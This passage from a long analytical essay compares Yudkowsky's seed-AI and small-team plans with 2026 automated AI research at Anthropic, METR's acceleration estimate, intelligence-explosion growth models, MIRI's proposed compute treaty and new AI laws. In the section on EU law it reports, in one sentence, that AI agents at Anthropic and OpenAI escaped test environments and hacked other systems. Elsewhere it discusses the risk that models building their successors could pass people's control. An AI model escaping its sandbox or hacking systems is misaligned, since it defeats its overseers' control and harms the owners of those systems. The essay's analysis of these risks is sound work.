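MIRI's current proposals are meant to address this problem. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) called for an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team then drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require any group of more than sixteen H100s, or equivalent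 chips, to be kept in a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 6 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would need five years to reach the limit of 10^24. A team could not reach that limit quickly without owning enough chips to come under inspection. At roughly $30,000 each, sixteen chips cost about as much as the Singularity Institute spent in a year when Karnofsky interviewed its staff. MIRI is now proposing to inspect groups with about as much money as it had when it hoped to build an AGI.

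The limits on research are necessary because a better training method could make the limits on chips useless. They are harder to enforce than the chip limits because people can work on methods with a whiteboard and a few processors. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. The old argument about a few programmers in a few rooms still applies here, though a hidden team would have to invent its method without the big experiments the leading companies rely on.

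Yudkowsky and Soares have reversed the institute's old position on who should build AGI. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people build superintelligence, because nobody knows how to give it the goals they want. It adds that stopping "might not even be all that hard". In 2010 the institute thought a treaty would be difficult to enforce. The growth of data centres is a good reason to have become more hopeful, though the politics may still be very hard.

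Other experts doubt that arms control suits AI at all. Taken as a whole, Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional forms of arms control ill-suited to AGI. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its industrial inputs. The institute also expects China to use an agreement to slow everyone else down while it catches up.

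The first objection is partly right. Missiles have one purpose, while the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors need to know how chips are used as well as where they are. But chips are among the inputs that countries compete over, and governments already restrict their sale. The fear that China would cheat is a reason to insist on verification, and would count against a treaty only if verification could not work.

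### The law at the end of 2026

Governments now have some power over the largest companies, though much less than MIRI wants. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The EU's AI Act, which grants these powers, already uses computing power to identify risky models. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

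The Act may not cover everything a company does internally. After AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI escaped test environments and hacked other systems, some lawyers argued that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, a company could avoid part of the law by not releasing its most dangerous model.

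In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Yudkowsky had imagined moving abroad if the rules became too inconvenient. A company that depends on giant data centres and export-controlled chips would find that much harder.

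In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). To enforce the narrower ban, inspectors would need to see what a company's AI systems were working on. Counting chips would not be enough, because the company could use the same data centre to serve customers during the day and improve its own models at night.

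### Dai's case against the race

In late 2025 Wei Dai returned to his old dispute with Yudkowsky in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, arguing that the plan would have been bad even if Friendly AI had turned out to be technically easy. Several of his reasons concerned people outside the team. Success would have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world. Most people would not have trusted the group with that power if they had known about it, so the group would have had to break widely accepted ethical rules. He also thought the plan had made it very hard for advocates of a pause to attract attention or money.

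Dai compared the plan with the Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 public appeal. Its signatories want nobody to build superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. A secret team in a hurry could hardly have met either condition.

One commenter accepted most of these faults but called them unavoidable. He or she thinks that superintelligence needs ideas and not much computing power, so people can delay it but someone will eventually build it. An international project like the physics laboratory CERN would have a fairer procedure, but it would still use untested philosophy and put a few people in a position to seize power. The commenter expected it to do no better than MIRI would have done in 2010, and probably much worse.

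This defence relies on the small-team scenario, which is a weaker foundation now than in 2010. If large machines are necessary, governments can delay the builders for much longer. But the commenter was right to ask Dai to compare the plan with an alternative, since a very bad plan can still be better than all the others. Dai's alternative was to delay AI and make people more intelligent first. In 2004 nobody knew that AGI would need warehouses full of chips, so he could not have shown that a delay was enforceable. His objections about trust and power did not depend on enforcement, because a group can decide not to build something even if it can't stop anyone else.

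Another commenter thought the plan would have been right if a team had a real solution, checked it many times, and worked out how to govern the result by "a sane and moral process". Dai asked what that process was and whether anyone had written it down. He thought a team that depended on speed and secrecy could not have had one, and the commenter did not produce one.

Others objected to Dai's description of the plan. One, who had spent years talking to MIRI's researchers, saw a "huge enormous gulf" between planning to take over the world and advising whoever was going to build AGI anyway on how to end the danger. The objection is fair for the later years, when MIRI said it was not trying to develop AGI. Dai answered that he was mainly discussing the period before about 2013, when Yudkowsky did intend to build AGI.

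The same commenter gave MIRI credit for stopping. About fourteen years earlier, Shulman had written that a main purpose of a small team was to be able to abandon a design it could not show to be safe. MIRI abandoned its main research programme in 2020, which a company with investors and customers would find harder to do. But MIRI stopped because its research was going badly, so nobody learned whether it would have held back from an AGI that it believed was safe.

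Dai also doubted that MIRI's later idea of a pivotal act would have removed the need for governments. He wrote that if an AGI burned all the world's GPUs, everyone would start building new ones the next day.

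## Automated AI research compared with seed AI

The ban on recursive self-improvement that Casar wants would cover work AI companies have already begun. They train a model, run many copies of it, and use the copies for much of the research that goes into the next model. If the next model is a better researcher, its copies may speed up the work again. Yudkowsky described a similar loop in 1999, but this one takes place at companies with thousands of employees and data centers, and none of them has written a seed AI.

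### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent in early 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

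Claude is best at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and eleven months later Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another test, a group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

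The evidence about Claude's judgement is weaker. Anthropic asked Claude what it would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the first copy's suggestion 64% of the time. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it did so only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often improve on a researcher's bad decisions but doesn't yet match the good ones.

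It is hard to say how much all this speeds up research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold acceleration very unlikely. In July, METR (2026) tried to estimate the speedup from the amount of code produced. Under a standard economic formula, eight times as much code yields 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that the new code is as good as the old.

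By September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure is about as hard for an outsider to check as Lenat's estimate that Eurisko deserved 40% of the credit for its fleets.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how such a loop might end. In early 2027 a fictional American company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model that programs better than any person. OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before, partly because it doesn't have enough chips to test all the copies' ideas. By September it has 300,000 copies of a better model, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a human, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Going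 from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

This is a fast takeoff, but it doesn't come from a small team, and OpenBrain's lead is fragile. Chinese spies steal one of its models early in the year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the things they could measure had moved in 2025 at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. They later raised the estimate to 75%. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

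### When doublings get shorter

A scenario can't show that the loop will speed up. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for evidence on whether it will. A software intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software without more hardware. They argued that this could happen if the gains from automated research outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.

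Let S be the level of software, defined so that when S doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research effort produces *r* doublings of S. Then each doubling of S requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but there are also twice as many AI researchers to supply it, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2. Equivalently, S grows at a percentage rate proportional to S^(1−1/*r*).

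If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the last, from twice as many researchers, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much effort and about 1.19 times as long. The difference quickly becomes large. Ten doublings multiply S by about a thousand, and if the first takes three months, the model gives these results:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
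|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6 years |

Here *r* plays much the same role as the returns on cognitive reinvestment that Yudkowsky wanted people to estimate in 2013. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one and slows if it is below one.

Nobody knows whether r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is above or below one. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Their more detailed model also allows for software reaching its limits and for researchers getting in one another's way as their numbers grow. They guessed that a software intelligence explosion had a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance of fitting in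 more than ten.

These estimates of *r* are weak. Davidson and Houlden, like Eth and Davidson before them, relied heavily on 2024 work by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The data also come from researchers who had more computing power every year. If some of their gains came from the extra hardware, *r* would be lower in the scenario being modeled, where hardware stops growing.

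### Waiting for experiments

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, which takes time. If a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. If waiting took up a tenth of the time, they could speed it up tenfold at most. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has encountered it internally, where Claude writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

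Sutskever argued in 2017 that the speed of computers limits which ideas researchers can discover. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* on LessWrong summarises Eth and Davidson's reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them. This works well for small experiments, but an experiment that uses every chip a company owns still needs all of them. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the most valuable improvements of the past decade give their full benefit only on large machines.

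In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. Labour seemed to be a good substitute for research computing as a whole. But when they accounted for the growing size of the leading models, and therefore of the most important experiments, the two seemed to be complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. An intelligence explosion is more likely if the first result is right. With only four companies and rough data, they could not tell which result was right, and the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to be large.

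### METR's estimate

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was the first detailed outside look at the pace of automated AI research. Its main conclusion was that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic had improved its models about twice as fast over the preceding year as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They also compared how steeply the company's models' scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into a single score.

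Since then the score had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to such tests than other companies do. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

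The unreleased internal models make it hard to believe that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue this.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This is the most important number for comparing Claude with a seed AI, but it is also the one the public has the least evidence for, because most of what METR relied on is redacted. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

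Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive. It invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), and a company in that position may welcome evidence that it is progressing quickly. However, METR took no payment, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly asking the industry to slow down at the time.

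### How much of the speed-up is Claude

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the rate of AI progress implies a much bigger effect on researchers' productivity. AI improves through better software and bigger training runs. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, and training runs kept growing at their old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, tripling software progress with the same computers takes nine (3²) times as much labour. Cotra's assumptions give a range of four to nine, and Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

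Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work time for each day that passes in the outside world. The effect is very large, which is one reason to look for other explanations.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread begun in 2024, suggests a cause other than AI for the acceleration. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's doubled about a year later. Each company sped up once, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training, only later. This fits the public record well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably helped start the speedup in late 2025, but it thinks AI explains most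 of why the speedup has continued.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects instead that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, since their extra ideas are worth little until they are tested. Tadepalli uses a formula from Redwood Research in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, tripling progress takes about seven times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only three times as much if computing power also triples. Once Tadepalli counts the extra chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Tadepalli is partly inferring what Anthropic would have done, whereas METR saw some of the company's computing data.

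These objections matter for the dispute about experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if research has sped up twofold because of added labour, computing power can't be as tight a limit as some economists thought. But if Anthropic also added a lot of chips, the twofold gain is much weaker evidence of what labour can do alone. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later, and regards an intelligence explosion as "far from inevitable". He is more confident that AI will soon be able to do all of the research than that progress will then keep accelerating.

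### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had already defined a dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with automated research as a plausible cause.

In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who had no part in METR's assessment, concluded from the public version that the company had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

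Under the policy, an expected acceleration counts as much as an observed one, but the difference matters to anyone trying to find out whether the loop is already running. METR thinks it probably is, while Anthropic has committed only to the view that it soon will be. A company should probably act before it is certain, so a warning based on a forecast is sensible, but it isn't further evidence for METR's finding.

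### The forecasters change their minds

The *AI 2027* team had revised its forecasts several times by then. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo thought that a company would be able to replace its human programmers with AI in about late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved this date to mid-2028, mainly because the length of the programming tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every four months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) switched to extrapolating how much AI was speeding up programmers, because nobody could say how long a task an AI must handle before it can replace one. The new method moved the dates only slightly.

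METR's report had a much bigger effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the original scenario. They all now expect that during 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

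In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, and they have not found a convincing explanation for the error. Simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line, also point to late 2027 or 2028, so the new forecast doesn't depend on the model alone. But several of the methods use METR's estimate, and their results would all change if that estimate were wrong.

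### Point by point

The table compares Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI in the early 2000s with what the leading companies were doing in late 2026.

| | Seed AI | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The program's own source code | Training code, data and methods, followed by a new training run |
| Hardware | Computers in the basement, perhaps a supercomputer for a few days | Data centres that cost billions |
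| People | At most a couple of dozen | Thousands in each company |
| Speed | Days or weeks | About twice the earlier rate at one company |
| Visibility | Hidden until takeoff | Known companies and buildings, private models and methods |
| Lead over rivals | Decisive | A few months |

Many of the other differences follow from the first row. A seed AI was supposed to understand its own design, but nobody, including Claude, can understand a large neural network that way. Claude can improve the code and data used to train a successor, but somebody then has to pay for the training run and wait for it to finish. The loop therefore needs a lot of hardware, and each cycle has so far taken months rather than hours.

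Some of the work resembles the old plan, in which an AI would optimise its own code. When Claude speeds up training code, Anthropic can use the freed chips for a larger model or more experiments, which can lead to a more intelligent model. Yudkowsky's four stages in the division of labour also fit quite well. Anthropic appears to be in or near the third, in which the AI does a significant share of the work and people still make the most important decisions.

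A new training run also changes the safety problem. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to keep its goals when it rewrote itself. Claude can't simply copy its goals into its successor, because the successor's goals come out of training and may differ from what either Claude or its developers intended. Anthropic worries that rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. But people can test each new model and stop, which they could not have done with a program that rewrote itself overnight. This safeguard becomes weaker as the time between models gets shorter.

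Automated research is easier to find than a seed AI because it needs data centres, but Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. METR needed weeks of access to learn how fast Anthropic was progressing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish figures on how much research AI does, how well people oversee it and where the computing power goes. These figures would help if outsiders could check them.

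Whether automated research could give one company a decisive lead depends largely on *r*. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart, neither copies the other, and the first doubling of S takes three months. The leader's software starts out twice as good. After the leader's tenth doubling, its software is more than 100 times as good as its rival's if *r* is 2, but only about 1.15 times as good if *r* is 0.8. The small gaps between today's companies are therefore compatible with both Yudkowsky's prediction of a runaway leader and Hanson's view that nobody gets far ahead. Copying would narrow the gap in either case. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model.

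### What the companies inherited

The language came from the earlier writers. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea of recursive self-improvement from Good through Yudkowsky to today's companies. Some of the same people are also involved. Amodei debated the institute's strategy, and Karnofsky, the institute's toughest critic, is among those Anthropic thanks for comments on *When AI builds itself*. They knew what a self-improving AI was supposed to look like long before they had a system to measure, which probably helps explain why Anthropic had a threshold for it.

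The companies seem to have reached the method independently. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 also began with a product for programmers, but Anthropic had its own reasons to start with code. Programmers pay well for help. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early 2026, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Code is also good training material because a computer can often check whether it works. Claude learned to program without the special "codic cortex" that Yudkowsky thought an AI should have.

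The growth model is built around Yudkowsky's question of whether improvements in intelligence can sustain further improvements. Its equations come from economists who study how research drives growth, and Hanson had wanted to settle the argument with tools of that kind.

The companies have moved furthest from the small-team scenario in their view of where progress comes from. Anthropic thinks that great insights arrive years apart and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at this work, so the company expects AI to speed up research even if it never has a brilliant idea. Yudkowsky hoped that a few brilliant ideas would make most of that work unnecessary.

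## The remaining case for a small-team breakthrough

Some people still expect a new idea to replace most of that work. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, made the fullest recent case in a LessWrong post, *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025). He expects a small group to build superintelligence with hardly any warning, using a method unlike today's language models and hardware almost anyone could buy. He thinks this would probably be a disaster, and hopes the people looking for the method keep failing. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance assume language models will lead smoothly to superintelligence.

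### The brain as evidence

Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about a hundred million similar repeating units, and he thinks they all run much the same learning procedure, which starts with no knowledge. The procedure can't be very complicated, because we have only about 25,000 genes, and they have to describe the rest of the body too. People developed farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that they had used to survive on the savannah, and they can learn to steer a new kind of robot without any change to that design.

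Yudkowsky made a similar argument from the size of the genome against Hanson in 2008. Byrnes also argues that language models lack what the brain has because they get nearly all their power from imitating human writing. A model that often sees a phrase in some context learns to produce it there, while a person who hears something puzzling tries to work out what it means. Imitation makes a model useful quickly, but Byrnes expects it to stop helping at around the limit of what people already know. Children can go further, as when deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a grammatical language invented one.

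On this view, companies make up for the missing method with huge amounts of computing power and engineering, and will never reach superintelligence that way. Byrnes says he won't argue for the claim that they will never reach it, although most of his forecast depends on it. He gives an example of something language models will never do: write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue, all without human help. A commenter objected that hardly any human could do this either. Byrnes answered that he wasn't defining AGI, and had picked something so hard that nobody could think AI was close to it.

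### From a toy to superintelligence

Byrnes guesses that an AGI as able and as fast as a person would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. He also says that training would take a thousandth of the computing power that companies were using in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. A commenter put the price of 3 × 10^23 operations at roughly $200,000. At that rate, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000, which the Singularity Institute could have afforded.

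MIRI's draft treaty would miss such a project. The training run would need a fiftieth of the computing power the treaty allows, and Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, too few to require monitoring. He thinks that once people know the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence.

Byrnes's most unusual estimate is that, once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks it would take at most two calendar years, and he wouldn't rule out a single training run that passes both points in the same week.

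He bases this on the difference between imitating people and learning from scratch. A language model reaches a fairly high level easily because people have already written down much of what it needs. A brain-like AI would be more like AlphaZero, which had no human games to copy and had to improve gradually from a low level. Few people would care about it while it was worse than a language model. By the time it could do valuable things that language models couldn't, its designers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then make it superhuman by enlarging it, speeding it up, or running many copies that share what they learn. If a detail still puzzled them, they could look for the answer in the 100,000 neuroscience papers that nobody yet knows how to fit together.

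This takeoff doesn't need recursive self-improvement. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized it, because an AI that can do excellent AI research is already past the dangerous point, and further gains would only shorten a process that was nearly over. In 2025, Byrnes thought the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away.

### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes anticipated his readers' most common objection, that if a much better method existed, somebody would have found it by now. He concedes that very profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered for long, but gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, since a proof can be short and elegant and still take generations to find. Mathematicians have failed to solve this problem about prime numbers since 1859, despite a million-dollar prize in recent decades.

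In November 2026, after Byrnes chose this example, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This supports his narrow point, since the proof was there to be found for 167 years. But he also predicted that language models would help researchers find the next method only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. If AI can help settle a problem like this one, it may well help find a new learning method, and the largest companies have far more of that help than any small team.

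Another commenter pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that the alternatives might all share the same limitation. The dispute is hard to settle, but the best-measured case of one design overtaking another, the transformer over the LSTM, favoured people with large computers. Byrnes later looked into the history of such improvements and stood by his forecast. He thinks the long series of efficiency gains comes from language models' dependence on data and computing power, a dependence that a brain-like AI would not share.

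### Weaker versions and bigger machines

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the most detailed criticism. He expects a weak version of any new method to appear well before a complete one. People would combine the weak version with language models, so progress would stay fairly smooth. He also expects the method to work first on a very large cluster, and thinks someone will use one to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The early version might need a thousand times as much computing power as the brain, and closing that gap would take time.

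He used Go to estimate how much more computing power an AI might need to go from the level of a skilled human player to far beyond the best one. He put that gap at about 5.5 standard deviations of human skill (a standard deviation measures how widely people's abilities vary). He estimated that a program like AlphaZero gains two to four standard deviations from each tenfold increase in computing power, so closing the gap would take perhaps 30 to 300 times as much. For AIs in general, he expected a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase at the point where they match top humans. If that rate held across the whole gap, closing it would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

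Byrnes replied that the weak versions already exist as toys. He argued that researchers will make them run efficiently at that stage, because nobody wants to wait a year for an experiment to finish. He doubts that adding imitation would help, since a person with an added brain module that made her repeat whatever she heard would probably learn less. AI companies already know about most of the brain's other tricks and use the ones that work.

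A second critic argued that natural selection keeps a change only if it helps straight away, so the brain's method must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are twenty such parts, researchers might find a few, get a mediocre AGI, and need years to find the rest. Someone else replied that steam engines also developed step by step, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece. Byrnes himself answered that an AI missing important parts wouldn't impress anyone either. Nobody knows how many parts there are, so this argument can't show whether the last stage would take 30 person-years or 30,000.

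Byrnes's own analogy to Go programs was less helpful to his case. He compared language models to the older programs, which played quite well, and the new method to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that on this analogy, language models would first automate a good deal of human work, and a new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources. That is very different from a breakthrough on a single computer in a basement. AlphaGo itself also came from a laboratory that Google owned.

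Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to the basement scenario, in which a team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. He would go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. He was more open to sudden jumps in general, giving a 10% chance that one worth at least two years of ordinary progress happens before AI can fully automate AI research. So most of the chance he gives to a sudden breakthrough doesn't involve a very small team.

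He also thought the AI boom was modest evidence against the scenario. Someone who expects slow progress should expect enormous investment along the way, but the basement scenario doesn't imply any particular level of investment. He guessed that the boom was about twice as likely on the slower view. Someone who had given the two views equal odds should then give the basement scenario about a 33% chance, while someone who started at 90% should only come down to 82%. Such differences in starting odds are one reason the disagreement has lasted.

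### Fifty people and $7 billion

Several companies are betting on new ideas too, though they have much more money than Byrnes thinks is necessary. The best known is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that it chose Palo Alto and Tel Aviv as the best places to recruit.

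In 2017 Sutskever argued that cleverness would achieve nothing without faster computers. By November 2025 he thought that computers were fast enough and ideas were scarce again. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), summarises his view that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and AI is now returning to research. He thinks more data and bigger models will still help, but are unlikely to bring another leap like those of the past decade. In his view, the main fault of current models is that they generalise far worse than people do, which is close to Byrnes's complaint.

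SSI resembles the Singularity Institute more than any other large AI company. It has one goal, a small staff and great confidence in its founder's judgement, and it published no research in its first two years. Investors still gave it $1 billion in 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, and it had no revenue as of February 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It then raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*.

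By August 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion and employed just over 50 people, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). That is about $140 million per employee. Nvidia agreed to invest about $5 billion, some of which SSI will probably spend on Nvidia's chips. The deal gives SSI roughly ten times as much computing power as before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026). SSI would have little use for that much computing power if it expected to need only an idea.

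Some investors also wanted to see progress towards a launch, Globes reports, which put pressure on SSI's plan to have no interim product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said on a podcast in early August that SSI planned to release its first model that month, according to 机器之心. People who follow the company believed the model could keep learning after training by changing its own weights as it read a document. Today's models mostly hold new information in a temporary window and lose it when the conversation ends. Solving this would be the kind of advance a research bet is supposed to produce, but the reports came from investors and from testers who didn't name the company, so they are poor evidence that SSI has done it.

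John Carmack's Keen Technologies is closer to the original idea. Carmack, who programmed the video games Doom and Quake, founded it in 2022 with $20 million. He has said that the code for an AGI might be only tens of thousands of lines, which one person could write. Richard Sutton joined him in 2023. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods win, which is compatible with joining a small team because he doesn't think researchers have found the best ones yet.

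Newer laboratories started with much more money. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long doubted that language models can lead to human-level AI, left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026 to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of human text, the feature of AlphaZero that Byrnes considers important.

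The table compares some of these sums with what the Singularity Institute was spending when Karnofsky interviewed its staff.

| | Money | In years of the institute's 2011 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2011 | $500,000 a year | 1 |
| Keen Technologies, 2022 | $20 million raised | 40 |
| AMI Labs, 2026 | About $1 billion raised | 2,000 |
| SSI, by August 2026 | $7 billion raised | 14,000 |
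| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion spent on computing and infrastructure | Nearly 20,000 |

SSI has a small staff, about the size of Webmind's, which Goertzel later thought had been too big. Its funding is small only compared with that of the leaders, who could spend in about nine weeks everything SSI has ever raised.

### What would count for and against the bet

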